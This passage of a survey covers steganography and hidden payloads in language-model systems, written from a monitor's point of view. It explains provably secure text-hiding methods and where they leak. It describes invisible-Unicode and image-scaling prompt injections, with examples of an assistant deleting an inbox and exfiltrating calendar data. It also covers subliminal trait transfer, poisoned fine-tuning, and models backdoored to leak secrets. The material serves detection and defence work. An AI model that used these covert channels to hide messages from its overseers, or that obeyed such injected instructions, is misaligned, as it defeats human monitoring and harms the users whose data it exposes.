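CoverTweet's tests don't have this problem, since its covers and stego objects both began as tweets by the same people. For generated text, the covers have to come from the same model as the stego texts. Dimgba and Williams (2026) did this in *StegoGuard-LM*. They had two open models, from the Qwen and Mistral families, answer questions on ten topics in about 64 or 256 tokens. They then made versions of the answers with payloads. One method used the payload to select each token from the eight most likely, at one bit per token. The other swapped synonyms and hid only one to four bits in a whole answer.

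Their detector combined 17 measurements, mostly of how probable two other language models found the text. They tested it on topics that they had left out of its training, with 104 answers in each group. At a threshold meant to keep false alarms near 1 percent, it gave these results:

| Answers | Area under the ROC curve | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 1 of 104 |
| Payload in every token | 0.986 | 51 of 104 |
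| Payload in synonyms | 0.725 | 1 of 104 |

For synonyms, the detector was no more likely to flag an answer with a payload than a clean one. When every token carried a payload, the detector missed half of the answers, despite an area under the curve of 0.986. It flagged one of the 104 clean answers, which is too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely, and the true rate could be as high as 5 percent. A more sensitive threshold found more of the payloads but flagged 35 of the 104 clean answers.

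Synonym substitution, the older method, had seemed weak because of its awkward word choices. It was harder to detect here, most likely because it changed only a few words, while the other method influenced every token. The payloads differed so much in size that the results don't show which method is safer for a message of a given length. The experiment also used only two models and simple versions of both methods, so other models and hiding programs could give different results.

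Anyone testing a detector for AI messages should use ordinary messages from the same model as covers, and report results separately for different lengths, payload sizes and kinds of text. If the covers are human-written, even a detector that has learned nothing about hidden messages can achieve high accuracy.

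## Provably secure hiding in generated text and where it leaks

The hiding programs in the previous section left traces because they changed how often a language model's words appeared. Since 2021, researchers have published methods that provably leave those frequencies unchanged, or change them too little for any practical test to detect. Where the proofs apply, a monitor who sees only the text can do no better than guess. Whether the proofs apply depends on the software, the hardware and the setting.

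### An encrypted message in place of chance

A language model only supplies probabilities for the next word. Separate software picks the word by drawing a random number. In the earlier example of "The train was", a number between 0 and 0.67 could stand for "late", one between 0.67 and 0.91 for "full", and anything higher for "empty".

A properly encrypted message looks like a series of random bits. If the software uses those bits in place of its usual random numbers, "late" still comes up 67 percent of the time, and the other words keep their probabilities. A receiver with the same model and prompt who sees the word "full" knows that the number formed from the bits was between 0.67 and 0.91, which narrows down what the bits could be. Over many words, the receiver can recover the whole encrypted message.

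The model's uncertainty limits the payload. The choice in this example can carry about 1.2 bits on average, and a word to which the model assigns a probability of 1 carries nothing. *OD-Stega* (2024) points out that a large language model's choices can become almost deterministic, which leaves little room to hide anything.

If texts with a payload have exactly the same distribution as ordinary texts, the KL divergence between the two is zero, and the square-root law no longer limits the sender. A detector that flags 5 percent of ordinary texts will also flag 5 percent of those with a payload, however long the texts are, so an alarm is no evidence of a payload. *OD-Stega* argues that even perfectly secure methods have some chance of detection because real texts are finite, but when the distributions are identical, that chance is just the false-alarm rate.

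### What the proofs guarantee

Cachin's definition of security covers every observer, while that of Hopper and colleagues requires only that observers with limited computing power have a negligible advantage over guessing. For a given detector, that advantage is

$$\left|(1-\beta)-\alpha\right|,$$

the gap between the share of stego objects it catches and its false-alarm rate.

A proof of security against limited observers usually works by contradiction. Suppose a fast detector could tell ordinary model text from text with a payload. Someone could then distinguish a cipher's output from truly random bits by feeding it into the hiding program and running the detector on the resulting text. Cryptographers believe that no fast method can do this to a good cipher, and if they are right, the fast detector can't exist. Trying every key would work in principle, but testing all 128-bit keys at a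 billion a second would take about $10^{22}$ years.

Three methods show how the guarantees differ:

| Method | Keeps the model's probabilities exactly? | Observers the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Meteor (2021) | No, it distorts them slightly | Those with limited computing power |
| Minimum-entropy coupling (2023) | Yes | Any, if the encrypted payload is truly random |
| Discop (2023) | Yes | Those with limited computing power |

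Gabriel Kaptchuk and colleagues designed Meteor to fix a weakness in earlier arithmetic coding, which has no proof of security because it reuses randomness from one token to the next. Yan and colleagues count Meteor as provably secure but note that it doesn't preserve the model's token distribution at each step. Its guarantee can hold only if the distortion is too small to detect in any feasible amount of text.

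In 2023, Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved the stronger result that a method is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense exactly when it amounts to a coupling. A coupling is a rule that pairs payloads with texts so that the payloads on their own stay evenly distributed and the texts on their own still follow the model's distribution. They also showed that minimum-entropy couplings carry the most payload.

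This result holds even against an observer with unlimited computing power, but only if the encrypted payload is truly random, which requires a secret key as long as the message. A payload encrypted with a short key looks random only to observers who can't search all the keys, so in practice we get the weaker guarantee, which covers only observers with limited computing power. The argument by contradiction above then applies only if the hiding program runs fast.

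Discop, by Jinyang Ding and colleagues, also preserves the model's probabilities exactly, but its proof relies on random-looking numbers computed from a key and so covers only observers with limited computing power. This restriction hardly matters for a monitor, since nobody has unlimited computing power.

### What the proofs assume

According to *Shifting-Merging* (2025), the sender and receiver must agree beforehand on a secret key, the model, the preceding text and the program that generates random-looking numbers. Hopper and colleagues had shown that secure hiding also requires being able to sample from normal communication. Anyone with a language model can do this for the model's own text, though nobody could do it for human letters.

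Yan and colleagues found that most methods need both parties to run the same model and read its exact probabilities. That becomes more expensive as models grow, and it rules out many commercial models whose providers don't reveal these probabilities. But Pang and Bai's *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* describes a method that needs only a service where users can set the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. A monitor therefore shouldn't assume that a closed model can't be used to hide messages.

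The prompt also causes problems. If the parties always use the same one, all their texts are about the same thing. If they change it, they have to tell each other the new one, and Yan and colleagues point out that this opens another channel outside the text, which the parties must also protect.

The proofs also compare text that has a payload with text the model writes without one. They don't show that either looks human-written, which is probably why Bai and colleagues' detector could pick out Discop's sentences among human ones. Someone who monitors an AI system already expects machine-written text, so the proofs' comparison applies there, and recognizing text as machine-written doesn't help the monitor find a payload.

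### Rounding errors and missing words

Computers store probabilities with a limited number of digits, and many hiding methods can match a language model's probabilities only approximately. Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2025), in *L2 · M = C2 Large Language Models Are Covert Channels*, measured how much text a monitor needs to detect the mismatch. They adapted a simple method of Cachin's that divides the possible tokens into groups of nearly equal total probability. More even groups make the hidden message harder to detect but reduce the payload.

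Their detector knows the model and the prompt, so it can calculate how surprising each token is. A token with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth has a surprise of 3. The detector compares each token's surprise with the average that the model's probabilities predict:

$$\hat D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(H_n+\log_2 p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the probability of the token that appeared and $H_n$ is the expected surprise, or entropy, at that point. In ordinary text $\hat D$ stays close to zero. The detector raises an alarm if a deviation from zero this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million texts.

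Gaure and colleagues tried this on probabilities from two open models, Llama 2 and the older GPT-2. A 1,000-token text from Llama could carry about 0.9 bits per token with little risk of an alarm, enough for a message of roughly 110 characters. GPT-2's next-word predictions are less certain, so its text could carry about 2.8 bits per token. In about a million tokens from Llama, the deviations looked reasonably like chance only when the payload fell below 0.5 bits per token, and even at 0.46 they didn't match chance perfectly.

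Gaure and colleagues cite a general rule that detecting a difference of size $\varepsilon$ between two distributions takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Detecting an error of 1 percent therefore takes about 10,000 tokens, while detecting an error of one part in 65,536, the finest step that 16 binary digits can express, takes about four billion. A few more digits of precision can thus prevent a monitor from detecting this kind of leak.

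Rounding can leave a much clearer trace if it makes some words disappear. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, cite a detector by Wenzhao Cao, Yaofei Wang and Donghui Hu that looks for "low-probability vanishing", an effect of finite precision. If a program rounds very small probabilities to zero, it never picks those tokens. If those tokens together make up 0.1 percent of ordinary text, an ordinary text of 5,000 tokens should contain about five of them, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1 percent. The general rule would require about a million tokens to detect a difference of that size.

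This clue works only if ordinary text contains such tokens. Many users set their software to leave out the least likely ones, as Gaure and colleagues did in their experiment, and then text with no hidden message lacks them too. The monitor therefore has to know which settings are normal for the system.

### Tokens that split differently

The sender's program works with tokens, but the receiver gets plain text and must split it into tokens again. Jiang (2026), in *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography*, gives the example of a text that begins "I'll call you this". The sender's model might write "week" and then "end" as separate tokens. The receiver's program reads "weekend" as one token, calculates the wrong probabilities from there on and loses the message.

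In that example the problem arises only twice in 100,000 tries. But a message takes many tokens, and Jiang cites losses of 5 to 10 percent of 128-bit messages with seven-billion-parameter models.

A lost message doesn't in itself expose anyone, but some repairs do. Several remove ambiguous tokens from the model's choices, which changes the probabilities and invalidates the security proof. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) introduced SyncPool, which keeps the probabilities intact but reduces how much data the text can hide. Yan and colleagues write that its capacity drops to zero when the model can use its whole vocabulary. Jiang measured a less severe loss, with between 14 and 43 percent of the text's entropy still usable, depending on the model and language.

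Jiang's own repair loses only 7 to 9 percent of the entropy, and the receiver recovered the message from all 1,800 texts in the main test. *ReTokSync* (2026) also leaves the distribution of the visible text unchanged, though Yan and colleagues note that it can't rule out every error. So this leak now reduces how much a careful sender can hide, but it need not give the monitor any evidence.

If the company that runs the model stores the original tokens, a monitor inside the company can check how often they differ from the standard way of splitting the same text. Ordinary generation also produces such differences, at a rate of up to 8 in 1,000 tokens in Jiang's tests. At that rate, and if the differences occur independently, only about 1 in 3,000 ordinary texts of 1,000 tokens would contain none. One of the older repairs avoids the differences entirely, so a long text produced with it could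 stand out.

### Sudden endings and different hardware

Most experimental programs stop generating text as soon as they have hidden the whole message. Yan and colleagues describe the resulting texts as obviously unnatural. If sentences average 20 tokens and the message can end at any token, about 19 texts in 20 will break off mid-sentence. A monitor can check for this without a language model, although a text that reaches a length limit may also end mid-sentence.

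This leak doesn't contradict the proofs, because the definition in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) compares outputs of the same length and so doesn't cover what the length reveals. A sender can fix the ending by letting the model finish normally after the payload runs out.

Hardware differences mostly cause problems for the receiver. Different chips and programs can round the same calculation differently, and Yan and colleagues cite evidence that hosted models don't always give the same probabilities for the same prompt. *STEALTH* (2026) adds that versions of a model that store numbers less precisely to save memory produce larger, systematic differences. A receiver whose model gives slightly different probabilities may misread the message, but the text still follows the sender's model and looks normal. Newer methods tolerate such differences, in some cases by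 carrying a smaller payload.

The same differences can mislead a monitor. Suppose the monitor's copy of the model overestimates the surprise of innocent text by 0.005 bits per token, and the surprise of single tokens typically varies by 1 bit. Over 1,000 tokens, that variation would hide the error. Over a million, the average is precise to about 0.001 bits, so the error is five times the uncertainty, enough to set off the alarm in Gaure and colleagues' test. As with Ker's biased image detectors, collecting more data makes the false evidence of hiding look stronger.

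### What remains for a monitor

A careful sender can thus avoid all of these leaks, at least in principle, but it is unclear how many senders will be that careful. Yan and colleagues observe that the field still lacks ready-to-use software, so at present a sender would have to adapt research code and get the precision, tokens, endings and hardware all right. Checks for sudden endings and missing words take little effort and may catch senders who make mistakes, though a clean result is almost no evidence that an expert isn't hiding a message. If good software becomes available, it could prevent all of these mistakes, and the checks would then find very little.

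Gaure and colleagues go further and call detection virtually impossible if the monitor doesn't know which model the sender used. They add that anyone who knows the model and its settings probably has other reasons to suspect a hidden message. This seems right for an investigator reading a stranger's email, but a company monitoring its own AI system already knows the model.

The strongest evidence is therefore probably outside the text. The two parties have to exchange a key and agree on a model and prompts, and a monitor may see that exchange or find the key on a device. They also have to run the hiding software somewhere. A language model that only writes text doesn't choose its own random numbers, so this kind of hiding requires control over the program that picks the tokens, or over its seed.

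A company that runs the model can keep that control by choosing each seed itself. It can store the seed and later use it to generate the text again from the same prompt. Ordinary text should come out the same, apart from occasional differences due to hardware. If an encrypted message replaced the random numbers, the two versions should diverge within a few words. The company must not let users set the seed, because methods like Pang and Bai's could exploit it. This doesn't help against someone who runs an open model on a private computer.

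A monitor can also reword messages before passing them on, as the wartime censor did with the telegram. Rewording may destroy a payload that no detector could find.

Anyone monitoring AI messages should control and record the random numbers used to choose the model's words, because a careful sender may leave no evidence in the words themselves.

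## Hidden payloads in model inputs

An outsider who plants instructions in a web page or an email has an easier job than a sender who must get past a detector. The payload only has to be readable by the model and go unnoticed by the person who opens the page or email. A monitor who sees exactly what the model receives can therefore often stop such payloads. A fixed rule can remove invisible characters, and text hidden in a large image becomes visible in the smaller copy that the model receives. Training data is much harder to check. Training on lists of numbers can change a model's preferences, and nobody has found a visible sign of this in the lists.

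### Characters that no font draws

Computers store each character of text as a number, under a standard called Unicode. A font turns these numbers into shapes that people can read, while a language model's software turns them into tokens. Some characters have no shape. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes a block of them, called tags, which duplicates the ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks but which almost no font draws. A sentence written in tags is invisible on screen, but several leading models have read such sentences as ordinary text and followed the instructions in them.

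*Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon Web Services, gives the example of an assistant that summarizes email. One message contains an invisible instruction to delete the inbox. The user sees a harmless email and asks for a summary, and the assistant may also delete the inbox.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic obey invisible instructions. Each of 30 trivia questions contained a hidden instruction to give a different answer, written either in tags or in a code made of two zero-width characters, with eight characters for each letter. The experiment produced 8,308 answers in total. Models that had no tools and no hint about the hidden text obeyed at most 1.1 percent of the time. When they could run Python code, which makes decoding easy, they obeyed between 0 and 11 percent of the time. The most susceptible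 models obeyed 98 to 100 percent of the time, but only when they could run code and their instructions also explained the hidden text.

An outsider who controls only a web page usually can't add that explanation, so the low rates are more realistic for such an attacker. But an assistant that reads thousands of pages could still obey hidden instructions in some of them. Also, none of the five models is among the strongest available now.

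A model that rarely follows hidden instructions may still notice them. Graves recorded the same result whether a model missed an instruction or read it and ignored it. Claude Opus 4 probably ignored some instructions it could read. It followed 32 percent of neutral instructions but only 24 percent of those that began by telling it to ignore all previous instructions, a phrase typical of attacks. The instructions with the attack phrase always came with full decoding rules, which should have made them easier to read, while the neutral ones often didn't. The wording therefore probably had a larger effect than these figures suggest.

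### Removing them by rule

AWS recommends deleting every tag character before the text reaches the model, so the monitor doesn't have to predict which models will obey. A Java program has to repeat the deletion until nothing changes, because Java stores each tag as two halves, and removing one tag can bring two loose halves together to form another. Deleting tags removes little legitimate content. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales contain tags, so the model receives a plain black flag instead, though a rule that spared only those three sequences would prevent this.

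Zero-width characters need more care because, as Graves warns, some Indic scripts and many emoji depend on them. Graves advises filtering for the patterns that hidden codes produce. General text cleanup may not be enough either. According to trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter*, the standard Unicode procedure NFKC leaves tags in place, and a rule that targets tags misses some other invisible codes.

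Detection tools can also miss what a rule would catch. Failure First, a research site, tested one tool on a clean text and on texts that hid messages in six ways. The tool correctly passed the clean text but missed three of the six methods. One of the three used tags, which a filter could have deleted without first detecting a hidden message.

Some providers have acted, though not always publicly. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* reports that Amazon's coding assistant followed instructions written in tags. AWS told the researcher that it had fixed the flaw by August 8, 2025, and would not issue a public advisory. AWS's Bedrock service also lets customers block text that contains tags. The Unicode Consortium deprecated the tags long before language models could read them, but they remain in the Unicode standard.

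Invisible characters can also help a defender. In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) put hidden identifiers in sensitive documents so that an AI service could recognize the documents and block them before its model read them. Each identifier includes a cryptographic code that ordinary text is extremely unlikely to match by chance, and the tests produced no false alarms. A service that deletes invisible characters should check for these identifiers first, because the deletion would destroy some of them.

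### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

Many AI systems shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. Reducing a picture from 2,000 by 2,000 pixels to 500 by 500 turns every 16 pixels into one. The resizing program gives some of the 16 more weight than others, so a few pixels can largely determine what the model receives, while the rest determine what a person sees at full size. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) showed that a harmless-looking picture can reveal readable instructions when shrunk.

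In the main demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The assistant followed the instructions in the smaller copy and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. It didn't ask the user first because its settings approved every action in advance. Trail of Bits, a security company, also got the technique to work on Gemini's website, Google Assistant and other products, but it did not report how often the attack succeeded.

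Anyone who looks at the shrunken picture can read this kind of payload, so a monitor doesn't need a statistical detector to find it. But Google's Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model received the small one. A monitor who shrinks the picture independently could also miss the text, because programs weight pixels differently. The safest check is to save and inspect the exact picture the model received.

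Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, and showing users a preview if shrinking is unavoidable. In its view, the strongest measure is to require the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. This limits the damage even from a payload that nobody finds.

### Data in the pixels' last bits

A vision model may never notice a payload in the least significant bits of a picture. Failure First hid messages in pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, changing each pixel value by at most one level, and gave such pictures to several models. None decoded a message from the picture alone. This is weak evidence, because the site doesn't list the models or the number of pictures. But the result is plausible, because a general vision model isn't trained to preserve a signal this faint. Shrinking the picture would also destroy most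 of the payload.

Such a payload can still matter if another program reads it, or if the model can run code on the original file. Graves's experiment showed how much difference running code can make with invisible text. A monitor should therefore check both which tools the model has and what it can see.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a preference to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. The experiment, which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated with freely available models, works as follows:

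1. The experimenters tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, goes through fine-tuning on 10,000 of the remaining lists. It never receives the instruction about owls.
4. A control student trains on lists from a teacher that had no such instruction.
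5. The experimenters ask both students to name their favorite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal much more than the control does. When van der Weijden and colleagues used politicians instead of animals, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers, while the student of the Trump-favoring teacher named him in about 78 percent. Both students were versions of Qwen, a Chinese model. Harmful behavior also passed from teacher to student in the original study, and *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) describes violent tendencies that passed between models through data with no references to violence.

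But the effect is uneven. In the replication, Qwen students trained on lists from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Ministral showed almost no effect. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect in only one of four models, and none for the more complex idea that AI is superior to humans.

In subliminal learning, the instruction about owls happens to change which numbers the teacher model generates. Nobody chose to hide anything, so this isn't strictly steganography. But a monitor's task is similar in both cases, and someone could deliberately use the effect to plant a trait.

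### Why a shared base model matters

When a language model processes text, it computes internal numbers called activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the owl instruction mostly shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, known as a steering vector. Training on the teacher's number lists gives the student a similar shift. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote its lists, the student acquired almost none of the preference for owls. Reversing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect.

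Within one model, the shift that makes "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. A student model that learns to imitate those numbers therefore also acquires the preference for owls. In a different model, "owl" may be linked to different numbers, or to none in particular, so training it on the same lists transfers much less of the preference.

The original study found that transfer through numbers required a shared base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small models whose training histories they could compare. They counted the students that were more likely to name the animal than any control student was, and measured how much the probability had risen for those students.

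| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

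The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is much weaker without one. The last column overstates the typical effect between different models because it includes only the small minority of students that beat every control.

Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found no effect when they trained all of the model's weights, and reported the strongest effect with medium-sized adapters. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected the second result by tuning the learning rate separately for each adapter size, after which the smallest adapter gave the strongest effect. After training on 25,800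 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with that adapter named cats 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights were all trained.

Full training isn't a reliable defense, though. Feng and colleagues found that it mainly needs far more data to produce the effect, and Tang and colleagues produced it in a small model with full training.

Another finding by Nief and colleagues matters more for testing. They trained a student model on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, always using the same opening instruction about being ChatGPT. With that instruction, the student named wolves in 98 percent of its answers. The rate was 13 percent with no opening instruction and about 1 percent with Qwen's usual one. The original model's rate was 9 percent. A monitor who tested the student only with a different opening instruction would have missed a strong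 preference.

### Looking for the trait in the data

After filtering, the lists contain nothing a person could object to, and simple classifiers have not helped much. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained one to separate a panda-loving teacher's lists from control lists, and the area under its ROC curve was 0.53, barely better than guessing. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), models that see hundreds or thousands of examples in a prompt can't identify the trait either. The paper also concludes that a model's activations and training gradients on such data probably wouldn't have revealed the trait to someone who didn't already know it.

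Checking what a text means is not enough to detect a hidden payload. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained student models on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model that preferred dolphins. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points even when the texts contradicted the preference.

Despite these failures, the lists must differ somehow from ordinary ones, because the student learns the preference from them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) measured how well a model predicted such lists under different instructions. The average prediction error was 0.410 with the teacher's own instruction and 0.516 with the model's default one. The difference, about 0.1, is an estimate of the KL divergence between the teacher's lists and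 ordinary lists. It is clearly above zero, so a monitor who knew the teacher's instruction could recognize the lists if there were enough of them. But it is hard to find that instruction among all the possible ones.

Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, searches for the instruction in three steps. It first puts a set of adjustable numbers where the instruction would go and tunes them until the model predicts the lists well. It then asks the model to put these numbers into words. Finally, it builds up the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the lists. In 18 of 20 runs, the result named the right animal. A closely related older method succeeded in 17, and seven other search methods never did.

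This is the best evidence so far that a monitor can identify an unknown trait from the data itself. But the main tests used the teacher's own base model and traits set by a written instruction. Anyone relying on the method would also need to know how often it finds a trait in lists from an ordinary teacher.

How often each number appears may be a simpler clue in some models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These draws kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. A monitor might therefore detect the Pythia lists by counting numbers, much as Westfeld and Pfitzmann counted pixel values, if it had ordinary lists from the same model for comparison.

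Finding the individual examples responsible is harder. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each example contributed to the student's preference and removed the highest-ranked ones. This worked well when the preference was for dogs but less well when it was for elephants, even in the same model. A better method is to look for the places where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers, but this requires several other teachers, which a monitor may not have.

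### Comparing several datasets

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents STIFLE, a method that looks for the trait in the changes training makes to the student's weights. STIFLE needs several datasets from one teacher, on different tasks, and trains a separate copy of the base model on each dataset. The teacher's trait should change every copy in nearly the same way, while the skills the tasks teach should vary from copy to copy.

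Suppose that the trait changes three copies by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units in one direction, and a skill changes them by 2, 6 and 10 in another. The skill has the larger average, 6 against 1, but it also varies much more. Dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill. STIFLE does the same for all directions at once:

$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

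Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ describes how the changes vary between datasets. The investigator can strengthen the resulting direction $\hat u$ in a model and see which topics start to appear in its output, or remove the direction. In tests with animal preferences, Egan and colleagues recovered the preferences without knowing them in advance and suppressed them with almost no loss of skill.

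STIFLE, like Ker and Pevný's search for unusual users, always returns some result, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person still has to judge whether the result means anything.

Testing a dataset by itself can also give false reassurance. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating, all with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. The model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 7 percent of the time, no more than before training. But when clean examples with a normal instruction made up 80 percent of the data, the rate rose to 16 percent under the grading-script instruction and didn't change under a normal one.

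Anyone who trains a model on another model's output should therefore record which model wrote the data, test that model for unwanted traits, and then test the newly trained model with the same opening instructions used in its training.

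## Hidden payloads in model outputs

An attacker can fine-tune a language model to leak secrets from its prompts through its choice of words. The public summary of *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) gives the example of a bank or hospital that doesn't want to send private data to an outside company, so it downloads a free model and runs it on its own servers, cut off from the internet. These precautions don't stop the leak if the attacker fine-tuned the model before the download. When the organization publishes text that the model wrote, the attacker uses a key to read the secret from it.

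In *TrojanStego* (2025), Meier, Wahle and colleagues fine-tuned models to hide 32-bit secrets in text that still read naturally. The models sent the secrets with 87 percent accuracy in answers to new prompts, and with more than 97 percent when the receiver combined three answers by majority vote. Thirty-two bits is only four characters, so a long password would need much more text. The encoding was also so simple that Westphal and colleagues could train classifiers to recover every payload without the key, but they also showed that a sender can make the payload much harder to recover.

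The leak is in the model's own probabilities, so a company can't protect itself by choosing and recording the random numbers, as it could against the provably secure methods. If the company regenerates the text from the same seed, it gets the same text with the same secret in it.

### Why output statistics are a poor guide

The bank could compare the suspect model's writing with that of the base model it was fine-tuned from. It would find a difference, but harmless fine-tuning also changes how often a model uses each word. A model trained on customer-service letters, for instance, will apologize more. The best comparison would be a copy that had the same harmless training without the leak, but the bank doesn't have one. Image investigators had a similar problem with cover-source mismatch.

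Westphal and colleagues calculated how small the effect of a leak could be. Suppose the software always writes the most probable word. To send its payload, the model must sometimes make another word at least as probable as the base model's favorite. If the favorite has probability $p_1$ and the needed word is second with $p_2$, the smallest possible KL divergence from the base model is

$$D_{\min}=\log_2\frac{1}{Z},\qquad Z=2\sqrt{p_1p_2}+(1-p_1-p_2).$$

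With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, $Z$ is about 0.975 and the divergence is less than 0.04 bits. Westphal and colleagues apply this to a code that divides the vocabulary into 1,024 groups, so each word carries ten bits. They conclude that a large payload could cause a smaller shift than ordinary fine-tuning does.

The example is too favorable to the sender because it assumes the needed word is always the second most likely. With 1,024 groups, the most likely word in the right group will usually be much less likely than that. If its probability is one in 10,000 and the base model's top two words still have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the same method gives a divergence of about 1.9 bits, some 50 times as much. The argument is more convincing at one bit per word, the rate in the experiments, because the right group then usually contains a fairly likely word.

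Perplexity and KL divergence rose in the leaking models but stayed within the range that Westphal and colleagues consider typical of heavy fine-tuning. Most of the models remained about as coherent as before, though one version of Ministral became noticeably less coherent.

Tests of ability were also an unreliable clue. Models trained only to leak lost an average of 9 to 33 percentage points on four tests of knowledge and common sense, but a model with more varied training lost only 2.7. Output statistics could still help a monitor who knows exactly what the harmless part of the training was and can repeat it.

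### Looking for the secret inside the model

To leak a secret, a model has to carry information about it from the prompt to the words it writes. Westphal and colleagues therefore look for the secret in the model's activations, using a linear probe. This is a simple classifier or regression trained on activations to read out one piece of information. The test has four steps:

1. The defender makes up 1,000 random four-letter secrets and adds each one to an ordinary request, such as a request for a short story.
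2. The suspect model writes 32 tokens in reply to each request, and the defender records its activations at four layers spread evenly through the model.
3. The defender trains a probe on 800 of the replies to predict the secret, and tests it on the other 200.
4. The defender repeats the procedure with the base model and compares the results.

If the secrets are much easier to read in the suspect model than in the base model, the suspect model may be leaking them. The defender doesn't need the attacker's key, because the defender chose the secrets and knows the right answers.

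Westphal and colleagues tried two versions of the probe. One predicts whether each of the 32 tokens carries a zero or a one, which requires knowing the attacker's code. The other doesn't require the code. It predicts the secret's embedding, the list of numbers that the model uses to represent the letters. Let $r_i$ be the recorded activations for reply $i$, in compressed form, and $\phi(s_i)$ the embedding of its secret. Training finds the weights $W$ that minimize

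$$\sum_i\lVert\phi(s_i)-Wr_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2.$$

The first part measures the prediction errors. The second penalizes extreme weights, which could fit the training examples by luck, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The score is the cosine similarity between the predicted and true embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

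Westphal and colleagues fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Ministral, each both by training all the weights and by training only a small adapter. At the last layer, the probes for single bits were usually right 95 to 100 percent of the time in the leaking models and about 60 percent of the time in the base models. They report an accuracy gain of up to 33 percent. The difference was small in the earlier layers, probably because the model turns the secret into word choices only near the last layer.

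The embedding probe showed a smaller difference, but it also worked when the leaking models had ordinary training mixed in. One such Llama model scored 0.51, compared with 0.18 for the base model.

Westphal and colleagues also tested whether the probe depends on the payload being readable in the text. They scrambled the payload so that nobody could recover the secret from the output. The embedding probe still scored higher than it did on the base model in every case except the fully retrained Ministral, but the probes for single bits succeeded in only three of eight cases. A monitor might therefore detect a leak without decoding any of the text.

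### Why the base model matters

Random guessing gets each bit right 50 percent of the time, but the probes were about 60 percent accurate even on the base models. The secret is in the prompt, so an honest model's activations contain information about it too.

In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the standing instructions of an unmodified Qwen3-8B, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers. Linear probes identified the first digit correctly 97.8 percent of the time. The best probes for the four digits averaged about 80 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Someone who saw only these results might wrongly conclude that an attacker had tampered with the model.

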